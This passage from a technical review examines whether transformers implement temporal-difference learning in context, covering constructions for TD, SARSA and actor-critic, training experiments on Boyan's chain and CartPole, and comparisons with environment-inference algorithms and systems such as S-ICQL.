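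The Decision-Pretrained Transformer in Dark Room has four layers, but it walked straight to goals that were often more than four steps away. If each layer made one TD(0) update to a table of values that started at zero, the values at the starting corner would still be zero for those distant goals. This rules out the simplest version of in-context TD for that model. But Dark Room gives the model coordinates, not one-hot features, and the number of layers limits how far value spreads less strictly when states share features.

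Suppose B's features were (0.5, 1) while A's stayed at (1, 0). The first layer would set w to (0.5, 1), which already gives A a value of 0.5. A gets this value because its features resemble B's, and would get it even if the agent had never moved from A to B. Shared features can therefore spread a reward to distant states in one layer, but this helps only if similar states have similar values.

The limit also assumes that C is diagonal, meaning that it doesn't mix the entries for different states. If the transitions were the same in every task, a suitable C with non-zero entries off the diagonal could remove the delay. It would have to contain the successor representation, a table of expected discounted future visits from each state to every other. In the A–B example, this table has 4/3 for visits to the same state and 2/3 for visits to the other. If C is twice this table, the first layer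 outputs the exact values, (2/3, 4/3). Theorem 1 covers this case, since it allows any C, but the transformer would then have the environment's dynamics in its weights. It could learn new rewards from the context in one layer, but new transitions would make its table wrong.

### Keeping the transitions or summarising them

Every layer reuses the original transitions, so the transformer needs more memory as the record gets longer. Zhao and colleagues ask how much of this memory is necessary. Their network first counts the transitions out of each state and averages the rewards to get P̂ and r̂, after which it can discard the individual transitions. It then computes a still smaller set of columns, just large enough to reproduce the first L value estimates exactly.

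The required number of columns is the number of linearly independent vectors among r̂, γP̂r̂, …, (γP̂)^(L−1)r̂. This is the minimum for any method that turns the columns into values by a fixed linear map for the task. The A–B record needs two columns because r̂ is (0, 1), γP̂r̂ is (0.5, 0), and all later terms are multiples of these. In a test with 2,000 transitions, 24 states and 30 updates, 12 columns were enough and took up about 2.5 kilobytes, compared with 383 kilobytes for the original construction.

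After this preparation, the TD update layers use the same P and Q as before, with C = I. The same attention layer can thus work on raw transitions or on a summary of them. In the second design, the network explicitly estimates the transition probabilities and rewards while building the summary, but it still finds the values by TD. Evidence that a transformer performs TD updates would therefore not show that it has no estimate of its environment.

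### Other algorithms from small changes

Wang, Blaser and colleagues obtain three related methods by altering parts of the construction. The simplest is the residual-gradient method. TD(0) adjusts only the estimate for the present state and treats the value of the next state as a fixed target. The residual-gradient method follows the full gradient of the squared TD error, so it adjusts both:

w ← w + (1/n) C Σᵢ δᵢ(φᵢ − γφᵢ′)

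This requires two more blocks in Q, Cᵀ and −Cᵀ, in the rows that correspond to the next state. The A–B example shows the difference in behaviour. With C = I, the first layer raises v(B) to 0.5 but also lowers v(A) to −0.25, although no reward was negative. It lowers v(A) because doing so reduces the error on the step from B to A, which is 1 + 0.5v(A) − v(B). Later layers have to correct v(A). The method also has a known bias when transitions are random, because it uses the same sampled next state twice, so Wang, Blaser and colleagues call their version naive.

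TD(λ) requires a different mask. In this method a TD error changes the estimates for earlier states in the trajectory as well as the present one, with less effect on states further back. The mask has a 1 for each transition's own state, λ for the state before it, λ² for the one before that, and so on. The layer then multiplies each TD error by a trace of recent states:

eᵢ = λeᵢ₋₁ + φᵢ

In standard TD(λ) the trace decays by γλ at each step, not by λ, so this is a slight variant. Putting powers of γλ in the mask would give the standard method if all tasks have the same discount factor.

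A trace removes the limit of one transition per layer. In the A–B example with C = 2I, the reward on the second transition would raise v(B) to 1 and v(A) to λ in the first layer. With the standard trace, v(A) would rise to 0.5λ. A shallow transformer could therefore use distant rewards if they came later in the same trajectory, but it would need a mask that encodes the order of the transitions in the context, which the mask for TD(0) does not.

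The third method is for tasks without discounting, where the aim is a high average reward per step. The value of a state is then the expected sum of future rewards, each minus the average reward. A learner has to estimate the average reward and the values together. The construction uses two attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, and adds a row of zeros to the prompt as working memory.

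One head subtracts from each reward the average of all rewards so far. For the A–B record, rewards of 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.5. The other head works on the memory row, which holds the difference between the estimated values of the next state and the present one. The layer adds the two results and writes the sum to the memory row. The rewards stay unchanged, so the next layer can subtract the average again.

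### Replacing linear attention

These constructions need attention scores that can be negative. In the A–B example, a score of −2 removes an error from its own column. Softmax attention makes all weights positive, so the same Q does not work with it.

*Beyond Linear Attention* solves this by moving the subtraction elsewhere. Each column contains the features of one state, the reward that follows, and two memory entries for the value of that state and the discounted value of the next. The projection that determines what a column passes on adds the reward to the discounted next value and subtracts the present value, which gives the TD error. Softmax weights then determine how much of that error reaches each state:

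v(s) ← v(s) + Σᵢ K(sᵢ, s) δᵢ

The weight K(sᵢ, s) increases with the dot product of the features of sᵢ and s, and the weights for each s sum to one. One head updates the value of each column's own state. A second head computes the same updates but shifts them back by one column, so that each transition also has the new value of its next state.

Softmax has an advantage over the linear version because it can correct for how often each state occurs, which a fixed C could not do. If nearly all the weight for a state goes to transitions that begin in that state, the update adds the average of their TD errors, regardless of their number.

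The convergence proof requires that, for each state, transitions beginning there receive more than (1 + γ)/2 of the attention weight, or 95% when γ = 0.9. If they do, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, down to a level that falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the context length. One-hot features do not guarantee this concentration. With two equally common states, each state's own transitions receive e/(e + 1), or 73%, of its attention weight, just below the 75% required when γ = 0.5. Doubling the feature values raises the share to 98%.

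*One for All* (2026) gives a similar construction for another non-linear transformer. Again, a measure of similarity between states determines how much each TD error affects the query, and each layer performs one update.

### What an existence proof can settle

A proof that suitable weights exist is weak evidence about real transformers by itself. Sufficiently wide neural networks can approximate almost any function, and Lin and colleagues have proved that suitable weights also exist for UCB-VI, which estimates the environment's transition probabilities. So for each account, there are weights that would make it true.

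Theorem 1 is more informative than a general approximation result because its construction is exact and very small. It uses one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks, and the same weights work for every task with the same number of features. Wang, Blaser and colleagues illustrate this with a 15-layer transformer on 300 random tasks, with five to ten states each and different transitions, rewards and policies. The average error of its value estimates fell as the context grew, while its weights stayed the same. This refutes the claim that a transformer must identify its environment before it can estimate values in it.

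Training may still not find such weights. The construction also assumes that each input column already contains the state, the next state and the reward, with the discount factor applied to the next state. In a written record of a game, these items would be in separate tokens, and a language model would have to bring them together before it could compute a TD error.

The theorem also doesn't establish where to look for TD learning in an arbitrary transformer. In the linear construction, the context columns hold TD errors. In the softmax construction, they hold values, and the errors appear only briefly inside the attention operation. A probe for TD errors in the residual stream at each context column might therefore succeed on the first network and fail on the second, although both run a form of TD.

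For a linear transformer with the same input format, however, the theorem makes a specific prediction about the entries of P and Q. With four features per state, each matrix has 81 entries. If C is a multiple of the identity, P must have one non-zero entry and Q must have eight, four negative and four positive, all of the same size. The other 153 entries should be zero, which a researcher can check directly in a trained network.

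## Do trained transformers arrive at this mechanism?

Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested this on a linear transformer with random initial weights. They left all 162 entries of P and Q free to change and trained the model only to estimate values. The learned matrices closely matched the construction. But in-context TD appeared only when the training tasks varied in both their transition probabilities and their state features.

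### Multi-task TD

The training method, multi-task TD, treats the whole transformer as one value function and corrects its weights with TD errors. Each task has its own starting probabilities, transition probabilities, rewards and state features. The algorithm generates a trajectory for the task and moves a window of n transitions along it. The window serves as the context, and a state just after it serves as the query. The transformer estimates the value of the query state, v̂. Moving the window and the query one step forward gives an estimate for the next state, v̂′. If R is the reward between the two states, the weights θ change as follows:

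θ ← θ + α(R + γv̂′ − v̂)∇v̂

The gradient ∇v̂ describes how v̂ changes with each weight. The formula uses only the transformer's outputs, so it favours accurate estimates regardless of how the layers compute them.

The tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. Each chain had ten states in a row. From each of the first eight, the agent moved forward by one or two states, with probabilities that varied between states and tasks. The ninth state led to the tenth, from which the agent could jump to any state. Each state had a random reward and four random features, all between −1 and 1. Almost no task occurred twice, so memorising the values of particular chains would not have helped.

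The transformer had three layers with the same P and Q, a context of 30 transitions and a discount factor of 0.9. Training used 4,000 tasks and about 1.3 million weight updates, and took around 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. Wang, Blaser and colleagues repeated the training 30 times from different random weights.

### The learned weights

In P, the bottom-right entry grew and the others stayed close to zero. In Q, the diagonal of the current-state block became negative and the diagonal of the next-state block became positive. After rescaling, the four entries on each diagonal added up to nearly −4 and 4, respectively. No rescaled entry can be larger than 1 in size, so all eight must have been almost equal in size, as they are when C is a multiple of the identity matrix.

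The rescaling is legitimate because doubling P and halving Q leaves the transformer unchanged, but it also removes the step size, so the match concerns only the form of the update. The published pictures of the matrices are averages over the 30 runs, so stray entries of opposite sign could cancel out. The researchers therefore also tracked the average absolute value of the remaining entries, which stayed near zero too.

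The same architecture could have learned the residual-gradient method, which needs two more non-zero blocks in Q, but training left those blocks near zero. Wang, Blaser and colleagues note that this agrees with practice, where TD usually works better than the naive residual-gradient method.

They also compared the transformer's estimates with those of ordinary batch TD after the same number of updates. This required a step size for TD, so they trained a copy of the construction in which only the step size could change, and used the value it settled on. They then made three comparisons:

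- Value difference is the squared difference between the two sets of estimates, averaged over states according to how often the chain visits them.
- Implicit weight similarity compares weight vectors. The researchers found the vector w that best reproduced the transformer's estimates as w·φ(s), then measured the cosine of the angle between it and TD's own w.
- Sensitivity similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients with respect to the query's features. It measures whether both estimates respond alike when the query changes.

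With one to four layers, both similarities came close to 1 and the value difference approached zero. The same happened in a larger test with 20 states, eight features and 60 transitions. For linear transformers these comparisons add little to the evidence from the weights, but they matter for models whose weights don't match the construction.

### One layer and unshared layers

With a single layer, training led to a different solution, in which the next-state block of Q stayed near zero. This matches the simpler one-layer construction, but it follows from the architecture. The transformer's output comes from the query column, where the next-state entries are all zero, so in a one-layer model this block only multiplies zeros. It doesn't affect the output and receives no training signal, so its entries stay near their small starting values. The one-layer result is therefore weak evidence that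 training finds TD.

Most transformers have separate weights in each layer. When Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained such models with two to four layers, both similarities rose to nearly 1 within a few hundred tasks. The weights matched the construction less well. In a three-layer model, the first layer was close to it, but the diagonal of the next-state block became fainter in each later layer.

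This is again harmless in the last layer, because no later layer uses what it writes to the context columns. But the last layer does use the middle layer's TD errors. A weaker next-state block in the middle layer changes these errors as if the discount factor were lower, so the layer does not perform an exact TD(0) update. Wang, Blaser and colleagues suggest that the layers take on slightly different roles and implement TD together. The outputs support this, but they can't rule out a related method that gives similar estimates.

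### Other architectures and tasks

A three-layer softmax transformer also produced estimates close to those of linear TD. Its implicit weight similarity rose during training, but its sensitivity similarity fell. This is expected because TD's estimate is linear in the query's features and a softmax model's generally isn't. When the researchers used only tasks in which some w gives the exact values, the sensitivity similarity also rose.

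This is much weaker evidence than the match in the linear model. Any two methods that estimate values well will agree to some extent, even if they compute those values differently. Three TD updates usually don't reach the true values, so close agreement with the estimates they produce would still be some evidence of TD, but it can't show what each layer computes.

To test more complicated dynamics, the researchers used CartPole, a simulation of a cart with a pole balanced on it. They varied gravity, the masses, the pole's length, the force on the cart and the time step. The policy pushed the cart left or right at random, with fixed probabilities for each task. Rewards and features were also random, so the transformer had to estimate values for arbitrary rewards, not balance the pole. After training on 10,000 tasks with contexts of 250 transitions, P and Q again matched the construction, with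 some noise.

A three-layer recurrent network with tanh activations gave a different result. As it trained on 4,000 versions of Boyan's chain, its error fell over the first 1,000 tasks and then stayed low. But its error increased when it was tested with longer contexts, whereas a transformer that performs in-context TD becomes more accurate. So the network had learned something about the tasks without learning to evaluate a policy from the context.

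Wang, Blaser and colleagues take this as evidence that recurrent networks don't acquire in-context TD. But the comparison is not quite fair, because each layer of the recurrent network had only four numbers to store information from all its past inputs, while the transformer kept every transition. A larger recurrent network might do better.

### When the tasks are too similar

In-context TD did not emerge when the transitions or the features were the same in every task, which is the most important limit on these results. Wang, Blaser and colleagues report this failure in one sentence, without data, and do not describe what the models learned instead.

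One possible explanation is that training can use the weights to store whatever stays constant. For example, when the transitions and features are fixed and only the rewards change, the weights can contain the successor representation. In the earlier A–B example, this gives exact values in one layer, while plain TD has not reached them after three. Training for accuracy would therefore favour storing the successor representation.

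It is less clear why TD failed to emerge when only the features or only the transitions were fixed. With fixed features, the weights could treat particular states differently, for example by relying on the third state always leading to the fourth or fifth. With fixed transitions but new features in every task, the model can't recognise a state by its features, so any shortcut must be more subtle.

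Fixed features don't always prevent a transformer from learning in-context TD. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang gave every task the same one-hot features and varied the transitions and rewards. Their transformer still learned the TD weights. It had 30 layers instead of three, and its training prompts listed each state's exact transition probabilities, so either difference might explain the result.

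These findings suggest that whether a model can rely on recognising familiar tasks depends on how much its training environments vary. If every task has the same environment, the weights can already contain it, so there is nothing to recognise. If the tasks come from a limited set of environments, a model could use the context to work out which one it is in and then apply stored knowledge about it. If every environment is new, stored knowledge about particular environments is useless, and the model needs a method that works on unfamiliar ones. The main experiments with Boyan's chain belong to this last case. None of the reported experiments covers a limited set, where recognition should be most useful. An experimenter could train on 1, 10, 100 and more distinct chains and see how many are needed before the TD weights begin to appear.

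Dark Room is much closer to the fixed case, since only the goal changes from room to room, so there is little reason to expect in-context TD from training on such tasks. The comparison is loose, though, because the Decision-Pretrained Transformer trains on optimal actions instead of values.

Environment inference doesn't always require a familiar environment, however, since a transformer could also count the transitions of a new chain. The linear model, with 162 weights and no feed-forward networks, had little capacity to do this. Its success shows that training can produce TD in an architecture very well suited to it, but not that training would produce TD rather than environment inference in a larger model capable of either.

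### A set that training cannot leave

The theory is meant to explain why training arrives at these weights. The earliest result, by Wang, Blaser and colleagues, covers a single layer and replaces the random weight updates with their average. It also assumes that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards, and that reordering the features or flipping the sign of any of them leaves their distribution unchanged. Independent random features between −1 and 1 meet these conditions.

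Under these assumptions, they prove that a certain set of weights is invariant, meaning that training never leaves the set after entering it. In this set, P has a single non-zero entry, η, in its bottom-right corner. Q has c on the diagonal of one block, c′ on the diagonal of another, and zeros elsewhere. The resulting estimate for a query state is

v̂ = −(η/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ(cφᵢ + c′γφᵢ′)·φ_q

The set is invariant because the features are symmetric. If an entry of Q multiplies feature 1 of one state by feature 2 of another, flipping the sign of feature 1 throughout a task reverses the update to that entry. The flipped task is exactly as likely as the original, so the average update is zero. Similarly, reordering the features gives an equally likely task, so all entries on a diagonal must change by the same amount.

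Only the weights with c′ = 0 perform a TD update. With any other c′, the model also credits a reward to the state that comes after it. The theorem doesn't show that c′ shrinks to zero, or that training brings the weights into the set at all. Because the theorem concerns one layer, it doesn't cover using one value estimate to improve another.

The theorem also applies when all tasks have the same transitions, since its symmetry conditions concern only the features. But in-context TD did not emerge in that case, so the existence of an invariant set is not enough to predict what a deeper model will learn.

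### TD weights as a minimiser

Wang, Chandra and Zhang extend the theory to many layers. They study a looped transformer, in which every layer has the same weights, and define the pretraining loss as the size of the average weight update:

J(θ) = ‖E[(R + γv̂′ − v̂)∇v̂]‖₁

This loss can't be negative, so any weights that make it zero are a global minimiser. The paper proves that the loss of the TD weights approaches zero as the number of layers L goes to infinity.

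The proof combines two bounds. The expected TD error of the output is at most γ^L times the largest reward, so it shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, L. The gradient grows no faster than a constant times L², so the product of the two approaches zero as layers are added, though this can take many layers. With γ = 0.9, the leading term of the combined bound is larger at 30 layers than at three, and becomes small only at around 100. The theorem therefore guarantees very little at the depths used in the experiments, although the actual loss may be far below the bound.

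A transformer could also minimise this loss without implementing TD. If it computed exact values in some other way, such as by first inferring its environment, its expected TD error would be zero, and so would its loss. Wang, Chandra and Zhang accordingly claim only that the TD weights are one of the global minimisers.

A model can have a loss of zero and still estimate values wrongly. If every entry of P and Q is zero, the transformer estimates every value as zero. Its gradient is also zero, because changing P has no effect while Q is zero, and vice versa, so the average update is zero. The theorem excludes this case by requiring P to have a 1 in its bottom-right corner, and it also restricts which other entries may be nonzero. But the example shows why a minimiser of J need not be a point that training reaches, or one that gives good estimates.

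The proof holds for any distribution of transitions and rewards, including one where the transitions never change. In the three-layer experiments, training did not produce TD in that case. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they concern transformers of different depths, but we can't use the theorem to predict which task distributions lead to in-context TD.

Its prompt also makes the problem easier. Each state appears exactly once, with its reward and its exact transition probabilities instead of a single observed next state. The transformer thus receives a complete description of the environment. This is convenient for the proof, but it removes the need to infer the environment, which is the part of the problem on which the two accounts disagree.

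The experiments in the same paper are more informative about training. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained a 30-layer looped transformer on 20,000 versions of Boyan's chain, in 20 runs. They used multi-task TD in one set of runs and Monte Carlo training in another. In Monte Carlo training, the target for each estimate is the discounted sum of rewards from a simulated trajectory, not a reward plus another estimate. The simulations ran for 200 steps, after which rewards have almost no weight.

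Both methods produced the TD weights, with mild and very similar noise. The layers learned to perform TD even when trained with Monte Carlo, which addresses the concern that the models in the earlier experiments might somehow have copied their own training rule. The trained models also worked on ordinary sampled transitions, and their errors fell as the context grew.

### The softmax version

*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the theory to softmax attention. Its algorithm, weighted softmax TD, works in kernel space, meaning that it corrects the values of states through the similarity weights described earlier (the kernel) instead of a weight vector w. Linear TD can also be written this way, with the dot product of the features as its kernel, because changing w by δᵢφᵢ changes the value of a state s by δᵢφᵢ·φ(s). If each state is similar only to itself, the result is TD with a separate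 table entry for every state.

The contraction condition described earlier requires a state's own transitions to receive more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention weight. This gets harder to meet as the number of states grows. With ten equally common states and one-hot features, a state's own transitions receive only 23% of the weight, far below the 95% required when γ = 0.9. To meet the condition, the non-zero feature values would have to be about 2.3 instead of 1.

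Even when the condition holds, the error is only guaranteed to shrink slowly. Each layer multiplies the bound on the initial error by 1 − c, where c is the margin above the required share. For γ = 0.9, c must be below 0.05, so the bound still allows about 46% of the initial error to remain after 15 layers.

The paper also proves that its weights minimise the same kind of loss in the limit, again for a looped transformer with restrictions on its weights. Here the order of the limits matters. The bound on the loss contains a term proportional to

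L(2 + γ)^(2L) / n

With γ = 0.9, the numerator is about 1,800 for three layers and 10¹⁵ for 15 layers. The context must therefore become extremely long before the number of layers grows. This may reflect the proof method more than the behaviour of real models, but we can conclude little from the theorem about contexts of ordinary length.

In the accompanying experiment, the researchers trained a three-layer softmax transformer on 3,000 versions of Boyan's chain, in five runs. They constrained some weights so that the layers could not overwrite the features or rewards. The learned weights were positive for the reward and the discounted next value and negative for the present value, as the TD error requires. This pattern emerged only after each column's attention had become fairly concentrated on that same column, which fits the contraction condition.

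The weights shown come from the point in training where they best matched the construction, so they are evidence that training passes close to weighted softmax TD, but they don't establish that it stays there.

In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), a linear transformer generates additional tokens, each of which performs one batch TD update, so the number of updates no longer depends on the number of layers. The TD weights again minimise a pretraining loss in the limit, under restrictions on which weights may be non-zero. This loss uses a finite set of sampled trajectories and doesn't require the exact transition probabilities. It reaches zero when the estimates satisfy the TD equations for each trajectory, so it too measures only the final estimates and not how the model computed them.

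None of these theorems proves that training from random weights converges to the TD weights rather than to some other minimiser. The evidence that it does is so far experimental, and it is strongest for small linear transformers with shared layers and varied tasks.

### The gradient-descent precedent

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a transformer can do supervised learning from examples in its input by performing gradient-descent steps in its forward pass. Ahn and colleagues later proved related results for linear transformers. Wang, Blaser and colleagues adopted much of this approach, including linear attention, the mask on the query column, shared layers and some of the comparison measures.

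If γ = 0, the TD error becomes R − w·φ, the error in predicting the immediate reward. Each layer of the TD construction then takes a gradient step that reduces the average squared error. If γ is positive, the update is no longer gradient descent, because TD treats the next state's value as fixed.

Critics objected that the gradient-descent result does not apply to pretrained language models. The transformers in that research were trained on prompts of examples from a single type of problem, such as linear regression. A language model is trained on ordinary text, and its ability to learn from examples is a by-product. Even if gradient descent solves regression well, training on text may produce a different method.

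The same objection applies even more strongly to in-context TD. The models in these experiments trained only on value estimation, and their inputs already grouped each state with its next state and reward. A language model has neither advantage. Wang, Blaser and colleagues treat learning in language models as a separate subject, since it usually comes from unsupervised training rather than reinforcement learning.

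The objection doesn't weaken the finding that small transformers can learn TD without being explicitly taught it. The softmax theory also answers part of the objection, since language models use softmax attention. But language models are trained to predict text, and theorems about value-estimation losses can't determine what that training produces. To establish that a language model computes TD errors, researchers have to find them in that model's activations and show that they affect its output.

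## Can estimated values also drive the choice of action?

The TD proofs described so far mostly concern policy evaluation. The transformer in Theorem 1 outputs the value of a state under the policy that produced the record, but it does not choose an action. Environment inference is an account of how a transformer acts. In-context TD can be an alternative account only if estimated values lead to good actions without a model of the environment.

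### From values to actions

Suppose an agent is in a hall with a red button and a blue button. One leads to room B and the other to room C. Room B has one exit that gives a reward of 3 and one that gives 0, while both exits of room C give 2. Leaving either room ends the episode. The record comes from an agent that chose at random throughout. With γ = 0.9, the state values under this random policy are v(B) = 1.5, v(C) = 2 and v(hall) = 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.575.

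These values are the same whichever button leads to room B, so they don't settle which one to press. To choose, the agent would have to compare the two actions by

E[r + γv(s′) | s, a]

and for this it must know where each button leads. Estimating state values therefore doesn't remove the need to know transitions, although the agent needs only the transitions out of its present state. The transformer in Theorem 1 has a more basic problem. Its input columns contain states and rewards but no actions, so swapping the buttons wouldn't change its input at all.

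Q-values avoid the problem because each one estimates the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. If red leads to room B, then q(hall, red) = 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and q(hall, blue) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent can compare these numbers without knowing where either button leads. Theorem 1 also covers Q-values if each input column describes a state–action pair and the pair that followed it. Every layer then performs a batch SARSA update.

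Blue has the higher Q-value under the random policy, but the best plan, worth 2.7, is to press red and then take the exit with reward 3. A policy's Q-values measure how good an action is if the agent follows that policy afterwards, and the random policy takes the worse exit in room B half the time. The agent therefore has to improve its policy, estimate the values again and repeat. Once it chooses the better exit in room B, q(hall, red) rises to 2.7. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* gives a construction for Q-learning, which can reach the same answer from the random record because its update uses the best next action instead of the recorded one.

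State values can also guide actions if the agent stores a separate preference for each action. In actor-critic methods, a critic estimates state values and an actor adjusts the preferences in proportion to the TD error. With the values above, pressing blue gives a TD error of 0.9 × 2 − 1.575 = 0.225 and pressing red gives −0.225. This raises the preference for blue and lowers the preference for red, although the agent's only record of where the buttons lead is the transitions themselves.

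### One attention block that improves a policy

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai construct a single one-head linear-attention block for each of these methods. For SARSA, the first n columns of the input are laid out as in Theorem 1, but with state–action pairs in place of states. The last column contains the number 1 and the current weight vector w, which defines the Q-values as w·φ(s, a).

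The block computes an attention score between the last column and each transition. With the right weights, this score is exactly the transition's TD error, δᵢ. Each transition then passes αφᵢ to the last column, multiplied by its score. Averaging these contributions and adding them to w gives

w + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ

which is the batch SARSA update. Unlike in Theorem 1, w is an explicit input and output, and the TD errors exist only as attention scores.

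Much of the control loop runs outside the transformer. Ordinary code reads the new w, picks the action with the highest Q-value (or a random action 10% of the time), collects 20 more steps and builds the next prompt. The whole loop is in-context reinforcement learning, but each forward pass performs only one update. Stacked copies of the block could perform several updates in one pass, but they would all use the same record, and SARSA on a fixed record only evaluates the policy that produced it.

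The theorem guarantees that the block's output equals the SARSA update, but it does not guarantee high rewards, because SARSA itself may produce a mediocre policy when the features can't represent the true Q-values. Still, the construction has no environment-inference stage. The vector w contains what the agent needs to rank actions, but no transition probabilities.

Liang and Lai also analyse supervised training, in which the transformer learns to reproduce the correct SARSA update by minimising the squared error. They prove that idealised gradient descent converges exponentially fast to a correct solution if the initial weights are close enough to one. The correct solutions form a curve, because one weight matrix can be scaled up and the other scaled down without changing the output.

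The proof requires that the training data be varied and that errors in the two matrices don't almost cancel each other out. Liang and Lai estimated the relevant quantities for their own tasks and found that the conditions held. But with their estimates, the theorem applies only to models that start less than 0.0001 from a solution, and the models in the experiments started more than 4 away from the nearest one. So the theorem doesn't explain why those models learned successfully.

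The experiments used random tasks with nine states and four actions. After 5,000 tasks, the cosine similarity between the learned and constructed weights was 1.000 for both SARSA and actor-critic. On 100 new tasks, the SARSA transformer had an average return of 0.41, compared with 0.42 for the teacher. With its weights frozen, the same transformer also learned a route around a cliff on a 3 × 3 grid, a kind of task it had not seen in training. It took an average of 4.56 steps to reach the goal, compared with 4.50 for the best policy and 52.84 for random movement.

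The type of attention made a large difference:

| Attention | Average return after 5,000 training tasks |
|---|---|
| Linear, one head | 0.404 |
| ReLU, one head | 0.219 |
| ReLU, two heads | 0.402 |
| Softmax, one head | 0.110 |
| Softmax, two heads | 0.136 |
| SARSA teacher | 0.403 |

ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so a single head loses either the positive or the negative TD errors. Two heads can recover both, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Softmax weights can't directly represent the sign and size of a TD error. *Beyond Linear Attention* avoids this difficulty for policy evaluation, so the poor softmax results are evidence against this design more than against TD in softmax transformers generally.

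In the actor-critic version, the prompt must also supply the features of the chosen action minus the average features of all available actions, weighted by their probabilities. The actor needs this difference to adjust its preferences correctly. When Liang and Lai replaced it with the features of the chosen action alone, the average return stopped at about 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the teacher. The critic's update was still exact, but the transformer lacked the information to compute the actor's update.

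### Algorithms that estimate the environment

The constructions of Lin and colleagues cover three other algorithms. Two of them are for linear bandits, in which the expected reward of an action with features a is a·w* for some unknown vector w*. LinUCB estimates w* by ridge regression and adds a bonus to actions whose rewards are still uncertain:

a·ŵ + α√(aᵀ(λI + Σⱼaⱼaⱼᵀ)⁻¹a)

Here ŵ is the estimate, the sum runs over past actions, α sets the size of the bonus, and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. The bonus shrinks in directions the agent has already tried. The transformer finds ŵ by accelerated gradient descent, using a number of layers that grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. For Thompson sampling, it must also compute matrix square roots, which determine the spread of the posterior over w*.

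The third algorithm is UCB-VI, for tasks with a finite set of states and episodes of fixed length. It uses estimated transition probabilities to look ahead from each action, which was not possible in the hall with state values alone. The table below compares all five algorithms with constructions.

| Algorithm | What it estimates | How it chooses an action | Explicit estimate of the environment? |
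|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | Q-values | highest Q-value, with occasional random actions | no |
| Actor-critic | state values and action preferences | at random, according to the preferences | no |
| LinUCB | reward parameters and their uncertainty | highest estimated reward plus bonus | yes |
| Thompson sampling | posterior over reward parameters | each action with its probability of being best | yes |
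| UCB-VI | transition probabilities, then Q-values with a bonus | highest Q-value | yes |

Constructive proofs therefore exist for both accounts. But LinUCB is not a clear example of either, because in a bandit the expected reward of an action is also its Q-value. The vector ŵ thus both describes the environment's rewards and supplies the Q-values. The gradient steps that find ŵ also closely resemble TD with γ = 0. UCB-VI is more informative because its transition probabilities and Q-values are different quantities.

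These constructions may be too complicated to arise in practice. For UCB-VI with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the transformer has 2H + 8 layers. The size of each column and the number of attention heads are proportional to HS²A, and the width of the feed-forward networks is proportional to K²HS²A. Dark Room has 100 squares and 100 steps per episode, so the construction would need 208 layers and columns with on the order of a million entries for each available action. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer solves most of the task with four layers.

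These sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary. UCB-VI also learns every transition from scratch, but the moves in Dark Room never change, so the weights can store them. The comparison makes it very unlikely that the four-layer model runs this version of UCB-VI, but the model could still infer the goal with less computation.

The learning guarantees don't resolve the objection either. Lin and colleagues assume that pretraining finds the weights that make the expert's actions most probable, then bound the difference between the transformer's action probabilities and the expert's. Like the Bayesian theorems, this guarantee doesn't establish which internal steps the model uses.

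It may also require an enormous amount of data. In the bound for LinUCB, the number of pretraining records needed to keep the imitation error at about √T grows roughly as T^6.5, so doubling the number of rounds multiplies it by about 90. The bound for Thompson sampling has another factor, which measures how much the behaviour in the records differs from the expert's. If the records come from random choices between two actions and the expert is always certain, this factor is 2^T, or about a million after 20 rounds. Real training may need far less data, but the bounds don't show this.

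The objection applies differently to the SARSA block, whose weights are simple. Training recovers them, but only when the correct update is the training target, so this is weaker evidence of spontaneous emergence than the policy-evaluation experiments provide.

### Two systems with a stage built in

Some researchers build value learning or task inference into a system instead of relying on training to produce it. Two such systems use the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues as a baseline.

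In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present S-ICQL, which combines both ideas. They first train an encoder to turn a short stretch of experience into a task representation. A decoder must predict the next reward and state from this representation and the current state and action. They then freeze the encoder and use a sequence of its representations to prompt a transformer that outputs a policy, a state value and a Q-value.

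During pretraining, the Q-value output learns to match r + γv(s′), and the state-value output learns to match the higher Q-values among the recorded actions. The policy output learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with

exp[(q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ]

where λ is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favour good actions.

This can combine parts of different records, which Liu and colleagues call stitching. In the hall example, one record might go from the hall to room B and leave by the worthless exit, while another starts in room B and takes the exit worth 3. Neither record contains the best plan, but the second raises the value of room B and therefore the value of the button that leads there.

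After pretraining on a mixture of good and poor behaviour, S-ICQL had a higher average return than seven other methods on all six tasks tested: Dark Room, two robot-arm tasks and three simulated walking or running tasks. In Dark Room it scored 66.1, compared with 60.1 for the next-best method and 22.1 for DPT. DPT's score is far below the 61.5 that Lee and colleagues reported, probably because the training data here didn't provide reliably optimal actions. On one robot-arm task S-ICQL's lead was negligible, at 653 against 646 with errors of about 30 on both.

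The comparison is most useful where Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time. In Cheetah-Vel, a simulated animal must run at an unknown target speed. Returns in this task are negative, so those closer to zero are better. In Ant-Dir, the unknown is the direction of travel, and in Reach, it is the robot arm's target position.

| Version | Reach | Cheetah-Vel | Ant-Dir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component (DPT) | 737 | −78.4 | 591 |
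| Q-learning only | 792 | −56.2 | 694 |
| Task encoder only | 752 | −63.7 | 784 |
| Both | 807 | −35.5 | 813 |

Each component helped in every task. Q-learning contributed more than the encoder in Reach and Cheetah-Vel, but less in Ant-Dir. In a separate test on training tasks with only suboptimal records, S-ICQL exceeded the best return in its data, while DPT and the version without Q-learning never did. This is good evidence that value learning helps when the data contains few good examples.

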